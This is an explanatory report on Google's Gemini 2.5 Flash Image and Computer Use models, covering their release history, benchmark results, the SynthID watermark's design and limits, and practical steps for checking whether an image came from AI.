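# Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use: capabilities, watermarking and safety documentation

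## What the two models do and how well they performed

Gemini is Google's family of AI models for text, images, audio and video. The 2.5 generation, released during 2025, includes a large general-purpose model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and cheaper, faster ones (2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite). Google built several specialised models on top of these. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, nicknamed Nano Banana, makes pictures from written descriptions and edits pictures that users supply. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use operates a web browser. It receives a written task and a screenshot, then chooses where to click and what to type.

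Much of the public information about the two models comes from Google's blog posts and model cards, which are short documents describing a model, its tests, its limits and its safety measures. The Computer Use model is the core of an AI agent, a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal instead of only answering a question. Testers must connect the agent to a working browser, and the software and settings they use to do this, called the harness, can change its score. People may mistake Flash Image's output for photographs, so every picture it produces carries a watermark, a hidden signal that marks its origin. Google's version is called SynthID.

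### Release dates, successors and current status

Google released Flash Image as a preview on 26 August 2025 and made it generally available on 2 October. It released the Computer Use preview on 7 October, according to Google's changelog for the Gemini API, the interface developers use to call the models from their programs.

The image model has had several successors, and most of them share its nickname, Nano Banana. Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image) came out in November 2025, Nano Banana 2 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Image) in February 2026, a Lite version in June and Nano Banana 2.1 in October. Praise or criticism of "Nano Banana" from 2026 may well be about one of these later models. Google was already making the February model the default in the Gemini app when Raisinghani (2026) announced it in *Nano Banana 2*.

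Google closed the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on 15 January 2026, but the general version remains on Google Cloud, the company's service for businesses. In September 2026 Google postponed its retirement there from 2 October 2026 to 15 March 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, and told customers to migrate to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image.

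Availability through the Gemini API is less clear. On 18 September 2026 Google limited "the 2.5 models" to customers who had actively used them before, but did not say whether this included the image model. On 1 December it began sending requests for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash to newer models. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's notices that runs to 3 December, contains no such notice for Flash Image. New customers probably shouldn't rely on having access to the image model.

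Google shut down Gemini 2.5 Computer Use in the Gemini API on 28 July 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a tracker of changes to Google's documentation, which lists Gemini 3.8 Flash and other Gemini 3 models as replacements. By then Google had added computer use to its general models. *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026) describes it as a built-in tool that was previously available only as the standalone 2.5 model, although Google's changelog lists it in two Gemini 3 previews from January. The 2.5 model never got past the preview stage. Developers can no longer repeat the 2025 tests through that API, so the published scores are most of the available evidence of how well it performed.

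### What Flash Image could do

The main attraction of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was editing in ordinary language. A user uploads a photograph, asks for a change, gets back a new picture and then asks for the next change. De Guerre (2025), in *Building next-gen visuals with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image*, gave the examples of removing a person from a group photo and fixing a stain. The hard part is leaving everything else unchanged. If the faces shift slightly with each edit, the photograph is useless after three or four rounds.

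That is also why Google emphasised consistency, which means keeping the same person, product or style recognisable from one image to the next. A children's author, for example, needs a fox to look the same on every page. Developers had often handled this by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on pictures of the subject, and de Guerre presented the new model as a way to skip that step.

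The model could also combine images, for instance by placing a product from one photograph into a room from another. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Image* lists a limit of three input images per prompt and ten output images. *Introducing Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, our state-of-the-art image model* (Fortin, Vernade and colleagues, 2025) states that the model uses Gemini's general knowledge of the world when it generates and edits images.

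At launch, Google relied largely on customers' reports as evidence for these abilities. The chatbot platform Poe reported that details survived several rounds of revision. *Gemini 2.5 Flash Image now ready for production with new aspect ratios* (Fortin, Raisinghani and colleagues, 2025), the October announcement, quoted the game maker Volley on response times under ten seconds and the animation company Cartwheel on characters drawn from arbitrary camera angles. These accounts are useful descriptions of what people built but weak evidence of quality, because Google chose which customers to quote.

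DataNorth's *Google Introduces Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for Developers* reported that, at launch, Google was still working to improve the model's handling of long text inside images and its factual accuracy. These weaknesses matter most for images like diagrams and posters, which can look professional but contain errors.

The price follows from a token count. Tokens are the units in which AI companies meter input and output, and each generated image used 1,290 of them. At Fortin and colleagues' rate of $30 per million output tokens, that gives

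1,290 × $30 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0387

or about $0.039 an image, and just under $39 for a thousand. The count was the same for every image, so a wide banner cost as much as a square. Input was a separate charge. In November 2025 Google cut the count for an input image from 1,290 tokens to 258, which made editing cheaper because every edit begins with an uploaded picture.

### How people ranked its images

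No formula settles which of two pictures is better, so testers ask people. They show a rater two images made from the same request by different models, and the rater picks one. An Elo score, a method borrowed from chess, turns thousands of such choices into one number per model. A win adds points and a loss takes them away, and beating a highly rated opponent earns more than beating a weak one. Only the difference between two scores carries meaning. On the usual scale, the chance that a rater prefers model A to model B is

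1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%.

Flash Image ranked first for image editing on LMArena at launch, ahead of Flux.1 Kontext and OpenAI's GPT Image 1, as Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 2.5 Flash Image* reported. LMArena is a public website where visitors vote between the outputs of unnamed models, and it had tested Flash Image under the codename "nano-banana". The ranking supports Google's claim that the model was "state-of-the-art" for editing in August 2025.

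Gemini 2.5 Flash Image did less well against the newer Flash model. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) reports side-by-side human comparisons of both models and several competitors. On overall preference in GenAI-Bench, a test of images generated from text, the 2025 model scored 942 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image scored 1073. Under the formula, that 131-point gap means a 68% chance that a rater prefers the newer model. The last column below applies the same formula to every category, using the newer model's scores without its optional reasoning and web search.

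| Category | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Implied preference for the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference (text to image) | 942 | 1073 | 68% |
| Visual quality | 929 | 1129 | 76% |
| Infographics (factuality) | 881 | 1074 | 75% |
| General editing | 913 | 1047 | 68% |
| Character editing | 952 | 1049 | 64% |
| Object and environment editing | 945 | 1018 | 60% |
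| Combining one to three images | 919 | 1016 | 64% |
| Changing the style | 862 | 1031 | 73% |
| Creative editing | 976 | 1031 | 58% |

The gap is wide for infographics, which fits the weakness in factual accuracy that Google admitted at launch. It is narrower for editing characters, one of the original selling points. Even at 68%, raters would pick the older model's picture nearly one time in three.

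The 2025 model had mixed results against other companies' newer models. Its overall preference score (942) was higher than those of Seedream 5.0 Lite (928) and Grok Imagine Image Pro (906), but it scored lowest of all the models in four of the six editing categories, in one case by a single point. Google DeepMind ran these comparisons itself and wrote some of the prompts around the newer model's new abilities, which probably widened the gaps somewhat. The 942 can't be compared with an LMArena score from 2025, because the two come from different raters and different sets of rival models. The faults listed in the 2026 card, such as blurry small text and confusion between left and right, are those of Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and aren't evidence about the 2025 model.

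### How Computer Use scored

Google DeepMind built Gemini 2.5 Computer Use by further training the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to control user interfaces. The model works from screenshots and proposes one action at a time. Its developers designed it mainly for web browsers and saw promise on phones, but had not yet optimised it for controlling a whole desktop computer. It may also share general limitations of Gemini 2.5 Pro, such as inventing facts and struggling with complex logical deduction.

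Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) contains the full results. Online-Mind2Web and WebVoyager use tasks on live websites, AndroidWorld uses tasks in phone apps, and OSWorld uses tasks on a desktop computer. Each result is the share of tasks completed.

| Benchmark | Source of the figures | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | OpenAI's computer-using model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
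|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Official leaderboard | 69.0% | 61.3% (Operator) | – | – |
| Online-Mind2Web | Browserbase | 65.7% | 44.3% | 61.0% | 55.0% |
| WebVoyager | Official leaderboard | 88.9% | 87.0% | – | – |
| WebVoyager | Browserbase | 79.9% | 61.0% | 69.4% | 71.4% |
| AndroidWorld | Google DeepMind | 69.7% | No access to the model | 62.1% | 56.0% |
| OSWorld | Developers' own reports | Not supported | 38.1% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

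Gemini leads in every row where it has a score, but the size of its lead varies. On WebVoyager it beat OpenAI's model by 1.9 points in the leaderboard figures and by 18.9 points when Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents, tested both. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was its closest rival in the Browserbase tests, trailing by 4.7 points on Online-Mind2Web. The desktop row has no Gemini score, so Google's claim to outperform the leading alternatives covers only browsers and phones.

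The test methods explain some of this. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025), the model got one attempt at each Online-Mind2Web task. Three people independently reviewed the goal, the agent's steps and its final answer, and judged whether it had followed all the instructions and answered correctly. An attempt counted as a success if at least two of them judged that it had. The benchmark's organisers validated the results separately, which makes the 69.0% the best-supported number in the table. The benchmark's rules forbid agents to leave the assigned website through a search engine, so Google DeepMind switched off the model's "search" and "navigate" actions.

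WebVoyager needed more changes because many of its 643 original tasks were out of date. One asked for flights on 17 February 2024, and another asked for the price of a purple iPhone 14 Plus that the shop no longer listed. Google DeepMind moved explicit dates into the future and dropped the tasks that were still impossible, which left 559. These changes were reasonable, but other developers ran the benchmark at other times and dropped other tasks, and Google DeepMind itself warns that self-reported results are hard to compare for this reason. With 559 tasks, chance alone gives a standard error of about 1.3 points on a score of 88.9%, so a 1.9-point lead over a model tested on a different list of tasks is weak evidence of better performance.

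Browserbase's figures are better for comparing models because it gave the Google, Anthropic and OpenAI systems the same tasks through the same harness, on the same websites and the same day, and people judged the outcomes. Two of the models also have WebVoyager leaderboard scores, and both scored lower in Browserbase's tests, Gemini by 9 points and OpenAI's model by 26.

The AndroidWorld comparison deserves more caution because Google DeepMind ran both its own model and its competitor's. To adapt Gemini to a phone, it removed eight browser functions and added three phone functions. For Claude, it added four phone functions and wrote in the instructions that eleven of the usual mouse and keyboard tools would not work. Telling a model that a tool won't work leaves more room for error than removing the tool, but whether this lowered Claude's score is unknown. Sonnet 4.5, the newer model, scored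 6 points below Sonnet 4 on AndroidWorld and also scored below it on Browserbase's run of Online-Mind2Web. Yet it was 19 points ahead on OSWorld in Anthropic's own figures. A poor fit between the newer model and the set-ups used in the first two tests would explain the discrepancy, but this can't be confirmed from the published numbers.

One of Google's accuracy figures for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use on Online-Mind2Web is higher than the other reported scores. Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) includes a chart of accuracy against delay, also measured with Browserbase's harness, and the chart's description puts the model at "70%+" accuracy and about 225 seconds. The model card gives 65.7% for what appears to be the same test, and the official leaderboard gives 69.0%. The chart may come from another run or a different selection of tasks, or its description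 may be loose, but Google DeepMind did not explain the difference in the post, the card or the methods document. The 65.7% is the safer figure because the card lists it with rivals' scores from the same source. Google's claim that the model was also the fastest rests on this chart, so it needs the same caution.

A harness can shift a model's score, and it can also lead an observer to credit the model with work that other software did. On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison tried the public demo, hosted by Browserbase. The agent went to Google's search page and appeared to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors, and he published a post about it. He then learned that Browserbase has its own CAPTCHA solver, and a longer video showed that this software had solved the puzzle while Gemini was still evaluating whether to try. Willison (2025) retracted the story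 and deleted his social media posts about it.

The same confusion can affect benchmark results. An agent will fail its task if a website blocks it, however well it reads the page, and a harness that gets past the block may let it complete a task it could not have completed alone. Google DeepMind says Browserbase's common platform was meant to even out differences such as how often websites block agents, but it does not mention whether the CAPTCHA solver was running during the tests. If it was, all three companies' models had the same help, so the solver would distort their ranking less than their percentage scores.

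## How the SynthID watermark works

Fortin and colleagues said at the launch of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image that every image created or edited with it would carry an invisible SynthID watermark. Google had announced SynthID in August 2023. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper published in October 2025, explains how the system works and reports that it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames across Google's services.

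SynthID checks a picture for a deliberately added signal, not for visual signs of AI such as a hand with six fingers. A picture from a model that doesn't use SynthID lacks this signal, so it should get a negative result however artificial it looks. Because the signal is in the pixels, it can survive when a website strips the C2PA metadata (signed information about origin) from the file.

### From a finished picture to an answer

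After Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produces a picture, a separate neural network, the encoder, adds the watermark by changing the pixels very slightly. The pattern of changes depends on the picture, so it varies from one image to another. The user receives only the watermarked version.

The user posts the picture, the social network compresses it, and somebody else crops it and adds a caption. When a journalist checks this copy, a second neural network, the decoder, has to work from it without the original picture or the prompt. The decoder gives a score that is higher when the mark is more likely to be present.

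The detector reports an image as marked if its score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate (the share of marked images reported as marked) and the false positive rate (the share of unmarked images reported as marked). Developers therefore usually choose a threshold that keeps the false positive rate very low, then measure the true positive rate.

Gowal and colleagues set the threshold by comparing a new image's score with the scores of known unmarked images, called the calibration set:

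p = (1 + number of calibration images that score at least as high) ÷ (size of the calibration set + 1)

If the set contains 9,999 images and four of them score at least as high as the journalist's picture, p is 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0005. With a cut-off of 0.001, the system labels the picture "marked", and no more than 0.1% of unmarked images should get that label by chance. The system can also run the reverse test against known marked images, and give no answer if the two tests are inconclusive. Both tests rely on the calibration images resembling the pictures that people actually submit; otherwise, the real false positive rate could be higher.

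### The training objective

Google DeepMind trained the encoder and decoder to make as few detection errors as possible without changing the picture too much. In symbols, for an encoder f and a decoder g, the objective is to

minimise E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ]

subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is an image, f(x) is the same image with the mark added, and τ is an ordinary alteration such as compression or a small rotation. The function ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first ℓ term penalises the decoder for failing to detect the mark in an altered, marked image, and the second penalises it for reporting a mark in an altered image that has none. E is the average over many images and alterations. In the second line, d measures how different the marked image looks from the original, and ε is the largest difference allowed.

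Unmarked images go through the same alterations in training, so the decoder has to learn to distinguish the mark from compression damage. The average in the formula prepares the system for ordinary handling, but an attacker can look for the one alteration that works best. Preparing for that means replacing the average with the worst case, a training problem that Gowal and colleagues describe as largely unsolved.

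### Why the mark is separate from the image model

SynthID's encoder adds the watermark to the finished picture, so Google can use the same system for all its image models, and engineers can update it or switch it off without changing the image model. Google has released five models under the Nano Banana name alone since August 2025. The alternative is to build the watermark into the process that generates the picture. Some methods of this kind cause no loss of quality, but the mark then depends on the model, so a company with many models needs many detectors, or one detector trained to recognise all the marks.

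Google also lets other companies use SynthID. OpenAI began adding it to its images in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. A SynthID mark alone therefore doesn't prove that a Google model made an image.

The drawback is that the encoder has to alter a finished picture while the user waits. Google DeepMind aimed to keep the extra time to a single-digit percentage of the generation time. It also wanted the decoder to be fast, because it expected websites and search engines to check images far more often than people generate them.

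### What the payload adds

A watermark without a message shows only whether an image is marked. SynthID can also hide a payload, a short string of bits that can identify the model or customer that produced the image. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity, attributed a fake photograph of the home secretary to OpenAI's tools because the image carried a SynthID watermark. A payload is one way to allow this kind of attribution.

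Reading the message is harder than detecting the mark. The version in the paper's experiments holds 136 bits, and after alterations of random strength the decoder read 99.59% of bits correctly. If errors were independent across bits, it would recover the whole message about 57% of the time (0.9959^136). The true figure is probably higher, because a few badly damaged images likely account for many of the errors. Developers add redundancy to the message because even a low error rate per bit can corrupt it.

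Google DeepMind trained detection and message reading as separate tasks, so the decoder can still detect a mark when part of the message is lost. This helps most with badly altered images. Under the harshest combinations of alterations, 98% of marked images were detected using the dedicated detection score, compared with about 92% using the number of correct message bits.

### Invisibility, robustness and payload size

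These three goals conflict because the watermark can change pixels only slightly. A stronger mark survives more compression but is easier to see. A longer message has to fit within the same visual limit, so each bit is more fragile.

The problem is worse for images such as two-colour logos and smooth gradients, which hide small changes less well than fine texture does. Gowal and colleagues discuss leaving some images unmarked, such as those that are almost one uniform colour. That doesn't fit well with Google's promise to watermark every Flash Image output, and the paper doesn't specify whether Google makes this exception in its products. The exception would matter little in practice, since few people would be fooled by an almost uniform image.

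Google's *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) warned that some edits in Google Photos, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background, might be too small for SynthID to label and detect. The warning may not apply to Flash Image, which is a different product. But the launch promise for Flash Image also covered edited pictures, with no exception for small edits.

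### Testing whether people can see it

No formula measures visibility well enough to replace human judgment, so Google DeepMind tested the watermark on people in two ways. During development, team members looked at the marked and unmarked versions of a picture side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. The target was a success rate between 40% and 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The test was demanding because the team could zoom in, had learned what earlier marks looked like, and included pictures it knew were difficult.

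In a test closer to ordinary viewing, outside raters looked for visible flaws in one version of a picture without knowing whether it was marked. If they reported flaws about equally often in marked and unmarked pictures, the researchers concluded that the mark was invisible.

For the paper's main comparison, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures with Imagen, an older Google image model, in 25 categories ranging from portraits to pixel art. For each watermarking method, they collected 5,000 ratings of marked pictures and 5,000 of unmarked ones. They included ten pictures with obvious flaws and discarded the ratings of anyone who spotted fewer than 70% of them. SynthID added the fewest visible flaws of the methods compared. Two others, VideoSeal-0.0 and TrustMark-Q, scored well on automatic measures of image quality but poorly with human raters, which supports the use of human ratings.

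"Invisible" here means that the study found no reliable difference. With 5,000 ratings on each side, chance could produce a gap of up to about two percentage points, so the study could easily miss a watermark that spoils one picture in a hundred. The pictures also came from Imagen, and Flash Image's output may be easier or harder to watermark.

### Results in the laboratory

To test robustness, the researchers watermarked 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and applied 30 common alterations, including colour changes, noise, compression, rotations, overlaid text and combinations of these. They ran one round with each alteration at a random strength and another with each at its most severe. They set each method's detection threshold to give an average false positive rate of 0.1% across the severe alterations.

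The table shows the share of marked images that each method detected. Where tied scores produced a range, it gives the highest value. StegaStamp dates from 2020. Adobe released TrustMark, Microsoft released InvisMark, and Meta released WAM and VideoSeal.

| Method | No alteration | All, random strength | All, most severe | Severe noise | Severe spatial changes | Severe combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
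| SynthID-O | 100.00% | 99.98% | 99.72% | 99.96% | 99.97% | 98.06% |
| WAM | 100.00% | 90.62% | 83.37% | 100.00% | 76.04% | 55.96% |
| VideoSeal-1.0 | 99.98% | 88.87% | 76.89% | 97.89% | 51.86% | 31.38% |
| TrustMark-Q | 100.00% | 79.02% | 68.87% | 99.99% | 25.92% | 21.72% |
| StegaStamp | 100.00% | 72.57% | 66.79% | 100.00% | 15.87% | 27.83% |
| InvisMark | 100.00% | 70.41% | 60.53% | 82.05% | 50.13% | 7.89% |

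Almost every method works on an unaltered picture. The methods differ when a picture undergoes spatial changes such as rotation, or several alterations at once, which is roughly what happens when people share pictures online. StegaStamp detected every marked image under severe noise, but it also left the most visible flaws.

Google DeepMind had some advantage in the test because it chose the alterations and tuned their strengths by hand. It had also trained SynthID to withstand a wide range of alterations, while the rivals ran with their published default settings. Image size could also have favored SynthID, which works at 512 by 512 pixels, the size used in the test, while most of the rivals work at 256 by 256. When the researchers repeated the test at each method's preferred size, SynthID still detected 99.72% of marked images under the severe alterations, and the best rival detected about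 79%. The advantage in training may have widened the gap, but it would have to be very large to account for all of it.

These figures are for SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partner companies. Gowal and colleagues did not publish the same figures for the version that marks Google's own images. Its payload size, threshold and how often its detector returns no verdict are also unknown. That version could perform better or worse than SynthID-O, so the 99.98% figure does not establish how likely Google's checker is to recognise a Flash Image picture.

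The missing false positive rate matters more now that anyone can use the detector. When the paper came out, only "trusted testers" had access to Google's verification service. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reported its full release on 7 October 2026. Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026) reported that the tool had flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation. Five cases don't give an error rate, because the number of unmarked images the tool had correctly cleared is unknown, but they are a good reason not to assume that the laboratory's 0.1% applies to the public tool.

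Even a false positive rate of 0.1% produces many mistakes when most images are unmarked. Suppose a website checks a million images, of which 10,000 carry the watermark. At SynthID-O's random-strength detection rate, the detector would find 9,998 of them. It would also flag about 990 of the 990,000 unmarked images, so roughly one flag in eleven would be wrong.

### Security against deliberate attacks

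Deliberate attacks are harder to defend against than accidental damage from ordinary cropping and compression. An attacker might remove the mark so that a fake passes as a photograph, or forge one so that a real photograph looks fake. Gowal and colleagues write, "Achieving perfect security is impossible". Their goal was to make attacks too expensive to carry out on a large scale.

Much of the protection comes from secrecy. Google keeps the encoder and decoder it uses for its own images private, and it can limit how many images a person may check. Making the mark depend on the image also makes it harder to reuse on another one. The researchers also explored a safeguard against forgery in which Google would store compact descriptions of the images its models had generated. A suspect image would then have to match one of these descriptions as well as carry the right payload. Storing the descriptions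 costs money, and false matches become more common as the database grows.

A software developer claimed in April to have reverse-engineered SynthID and undermined its protection, but Google denied this (Weatherbed, 2026, *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*).

If someone finds a weakness in SynthID, how well Google can fix it depends on whether it lies in the decoder or the encoder. Google can update the decoder at any time, and the new version will also work on old images. A better encoder helps only with new images, because the billions already in circulation keep their original watermarks. Google must keep recognising those watermarks for as long as it wants to identify the images.

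## How to check whether an image came from Google's AI

Anyone can now test an image for a SynthID mark, but to work out where the picture came from, a person has to combine the result with other information. A sensible order is:

1. Find the earliest and best-quality copy of the image.
2. Look for a visible AI mark.
3. Read any C2PA metadata.
4. Run a SynthID check.
5. If a chatbot reported the result, repeat the check in a fresh chat.
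6. Compare the result with other evidence about the picture.

The first five steps can turn up signs that AI made or edited a picture. They can't show that it is real.

### Who can run a SynthID check

In May 2025, *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) announced a web portal for checking whether an image carries the watermark. The portal was at first open only to early testers, with a waiting list for journalists and researchers, so most people who came across a Flash Image picture that August couldn't use it.

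Google added a check to the Gemini app on 20 November 2025. Users upload an image and ask whether Google AI made it (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). They had done this 50 million times by May 2026, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* now lists Search and Chrome as other places to run the check.

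The portal has been open to anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account since its public release in October 2026. A Google representative confirmed that there was no other way to log in (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). OpenAI runs a third tool for its own output.

| Tool | Open to the public since | SynthID marks it detects | Reads C2PA metadata |
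|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | November 2025 | Google's only | Yes, on the web and Android |
| SynthID Detector portal | October 2026 | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | No |
| OpenAI's verification tool | May 2026 | OpenAI's only | Yes |

Gemini takes one file at a time and allows about ten image checks in 24 hours. The portal also has a daily limit, and its terms ban automated bulk checking. These limits inconvenience fact-checkers but also help protect the watermark from attackers. The portal deletes each upload after returning a result but keeps a digital fingerprint of the file for 24 hours, which may matter to a journalist with a sensitive picture.

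### The copy, the visible mark and the metadata

Reposting can weaken the watermark, so the portal's guidance is to upload the highest-quality file available. If only a screenshot is available, Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* recommends cropping tightly around the picture and not uploading a collage. A reverse image search can help find earlier copies, though the oldest one it finds isn't necessarily the first one posted. It may also find the photograph that somebody altered, which is often more informative than a watermark.

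A visible mark is the easiest sign to check, but also the easiest to fake. Someone can crop it out of an AI image or paste one onto a real photograph to discredit it. A missing mark has been even weaker evidence that an image isn't from Google's AI since August 2026, when Google began letting users remove visible marks from its AI content. An unmarked image may now have come straight from Google's tools. The invisible SynthID mark stays, according to Bonk (2026) in *Google Will Now Allow Users To Remove Visible Watermarks From AI Content*.

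C2PA metadata, which Google and OpenAI call "Content Credentials", can be much more detailed than a watermark. It can list the company that signed the file, the edits people made and whether they used AI. Cameras and ordinary editing software can add it too, so anyone checking an image has to read the metadata, because its presence alone isn't a sign of AI.

This metadata is easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, screenshots and file format changes among the things that can remove or break it. Missing metadata is therefore normal for a picture from social media.

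Missing C2PA metadata is also weak evidence that an image did not come from Flash Image, because some of the model's pictures may never have had it. When Kohli and Richardson announced in November 2025 that Google would embed this metadata in images, they named only Nano Banana Pro, the successor model, and said they hoped to extend the practice to more products. Flash Image had been available for almost three months by then.

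An error message could be a sign of tampering, but an honest photographer could easily get one too. Gemini reports C2PA metadata as invalid if someone has changed the file without updating the signed history. It may also reject metadata that is older than version 2.2 of the standard or comes from a product missing from C2PA's official list, and it can't read metadata that an app stores separately from the file.

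### What the SynthID result means

The portal shows only whether it detected a watermark in an image. Gemini can also return an unclear result, which may happen with very simple pictures and small edits.

A positive result means that an AI model probably created *or edited* the picture. Removing a stain from a shirt, an edit Google advertised for Flash Image, may leave the same kind of mark as generating the whole scene. For video and audio, the portal shows which segments are marked, but for images it reports only whether there is a mark. A SynthID mark on a news photograph is a good reason to ask what somebody changed, but it doesn't establish that the event never happened.

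If Gemini finds no SynthID watermark in an image, Google AI may still have created or edited it. Google's help page is misleading on this point. It says that a negative result means Google AI did not create or edit the image, but further down it says that the watermark may go undetected after many alterations. The later statement matches the portal's guidance that a negative result doesn't entirely rule out AI. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, noted in a 2026 guide that people have built tools that they claim remove SynthID marks.

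Even when a check correctly finds no SynthID watermark, the image may still be AI-generated. It could have come from a model that doesn't use SynthID, or from one whose developer adopted it only after the image was made.

### Whose mark it is

A SynthID mark was strong evidence of Google's involvement until 19 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that it was adding the watermark to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. OpenAI had attached C2PA metadata to its images since 2024. In July, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) listed Apple, Nvidia, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-software company ElevenLabs as partners alongside OpenAI.

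A positive result from the portal now means that one of several companies' tools was probably involved. To find out whether it was Google's, a user can run the same file through Gemini, which recognises only Google's marks. If Gemini finds none, OpenAI's tool is the next one to try.

A negative result from OpenAI's tool is as inconclusive as one from Google's. OpenAI warns developers that its tool may find nothing if the image came from an older OpenAI model, the watermark has degraded or someone has stripped the metadata.

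Google describes a positive result in Gemini only as a sign of "Google's AI models", so the check can't distinguish the original Nano Banana from its successors. The posting date can rule out the successors if the picture appeared before Nano Banana Pro came out in November 2025, although an older Google model such as Imagen could still have made it.

### How often a positive result is right

False alarms matter most when marked images are rare. As an illustration, suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The share of positive results that are right is

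(0.95 × Google's images) ÷ (0.95 × Google's images + 0.001 × other images)

The table applies this to two collections of 10,000 images. For simplicity, the detector looks only for Google's marks, and the rates already account for any damage to the images.

| | 200 images are Google's | 10 images are Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Google's images that test positive | 190 | 9.5 |
| Other images that test positive | 9.8 | 10 |
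| Share of positive results that are right | 95% | 49% |
| Google's images that the detector misses | 10 | 0.5 |

Both collections produce about ten false alarms, but the second contains so few Google images that false alarms make up half of its positive results.

Simons wrote that a SynthID watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated a file. That's reasonable for a picture that already looks suspicious. If there was an even chance that Google's AI made it, a positive result raises the chance to 99.9% at these rates. But Simons's claim is a poor rule for a news agency that screens thousands of ordinary photographs a day.

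If there was an even chance before the check that Google's AI made the picture, a negative result lowers that chance to about 5%. But the same result makes every other explanation more likely, including that another company's AI made it.

Running the same file through the detector again probably won't correct a false alarm, because the pixels haven't changed. Repeating a check in Gemini is still worthwhile, because the chatbot can make its own mistakes.

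### When the chatbot gets the result wrong

In the Gemini app, the SynthID decoder is separate from the chatbot that reports its result. The chatbot has to send the file to the decoder, match the result to the right file and describe it, and may add its own assessment. At launch, Kohli and Richardson said that Gemini would check for the watermark and "use its own reasoning" in its reply.

In a trial described in PetaPixel's *You Can Now Ask Google Gemini Whether an Image is AI-Generated* (2025), the tester uploaded a picture made by ChatGPT, which did not use SynthID at the time. Gemini found no SynthID mark but correctly identified the picture as AI-generated from visible signs. A user who skims such a reply could easily mistake it for a watermark detection.

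The best-known failure involved a photograph of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong, whom federal agents had arrested in Minnesota. On 22 January 2026 the White House posted a version in which she was crying. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* describes three checks its reporters ran that day. They first gave Gemini the White House file, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and an earlier version in which she looked calm. Gemini replied that, according to SynthID, Google AI had probably generated or modified the first two, and that the third appeared to be the original.

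The Intercept published the finding, and a Google spokesperson said the company couldn't reproduce it. When the reporters tried again, Gemini didn't mention SynthID, called the White House picture authentic and described Levy Armstrong as "stoic", although they had asked about the version with tears. In the third check, less than an hour later, Gemini said that SynthID showed the image was *not* made with Google AI.

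The second answer looks like a chatbot failure, since there is no sign that Gemini used the detector and its description fits the other photograph. The first and third answers are harder to explain, because the detector may have raised a false alarm or missed a real watermark, or the chatbot may have misreported a result. Google asked for the exact wording of the first prompt, which the reporters hadn't saved. Its spokesperson said, "We’re trying to understand the discrepancy", and later had nothing to add. The Intercept revised its original story and headline on 24 January. Nobody established which tool had altered the photograph, so the case isn't evidence about Flash Image in particular.

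Lead Stories, a fact-checking website, found a clearer fault in July. For *Warning*, Schenk made a picture of a robot with Gemini and took a photograph of a person with a phone, then prepared a short video of each. In each of four separate chats, he uploaded one file, either AI-made or real, and asked whether it had a SynthID watermark. He then uploaded its counterpart in the same chat and asked again.

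In all four chats, Gemini repeated its first answer for the second file. It reported a watermark in a real photograph uploaded after an AI picture, and no watermark in an AI picture uploaded after a real photograph. Several colleagues reproduced the problem with other files, even when the first was an image and the second a video. Gemini displayed a message each time that it was connecting to the detector, so the error probably occurred between the detector and the reply. Lead Stories advised users to start a new chat for every file.

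Google told Lead Stories on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the problem worldwide, and the website's tests appeared to confirm this. Schenk didn't name the model that made the robot picture. It was probably released after Flash Image, because Google had made a newer model the default in the Gemini app in February.

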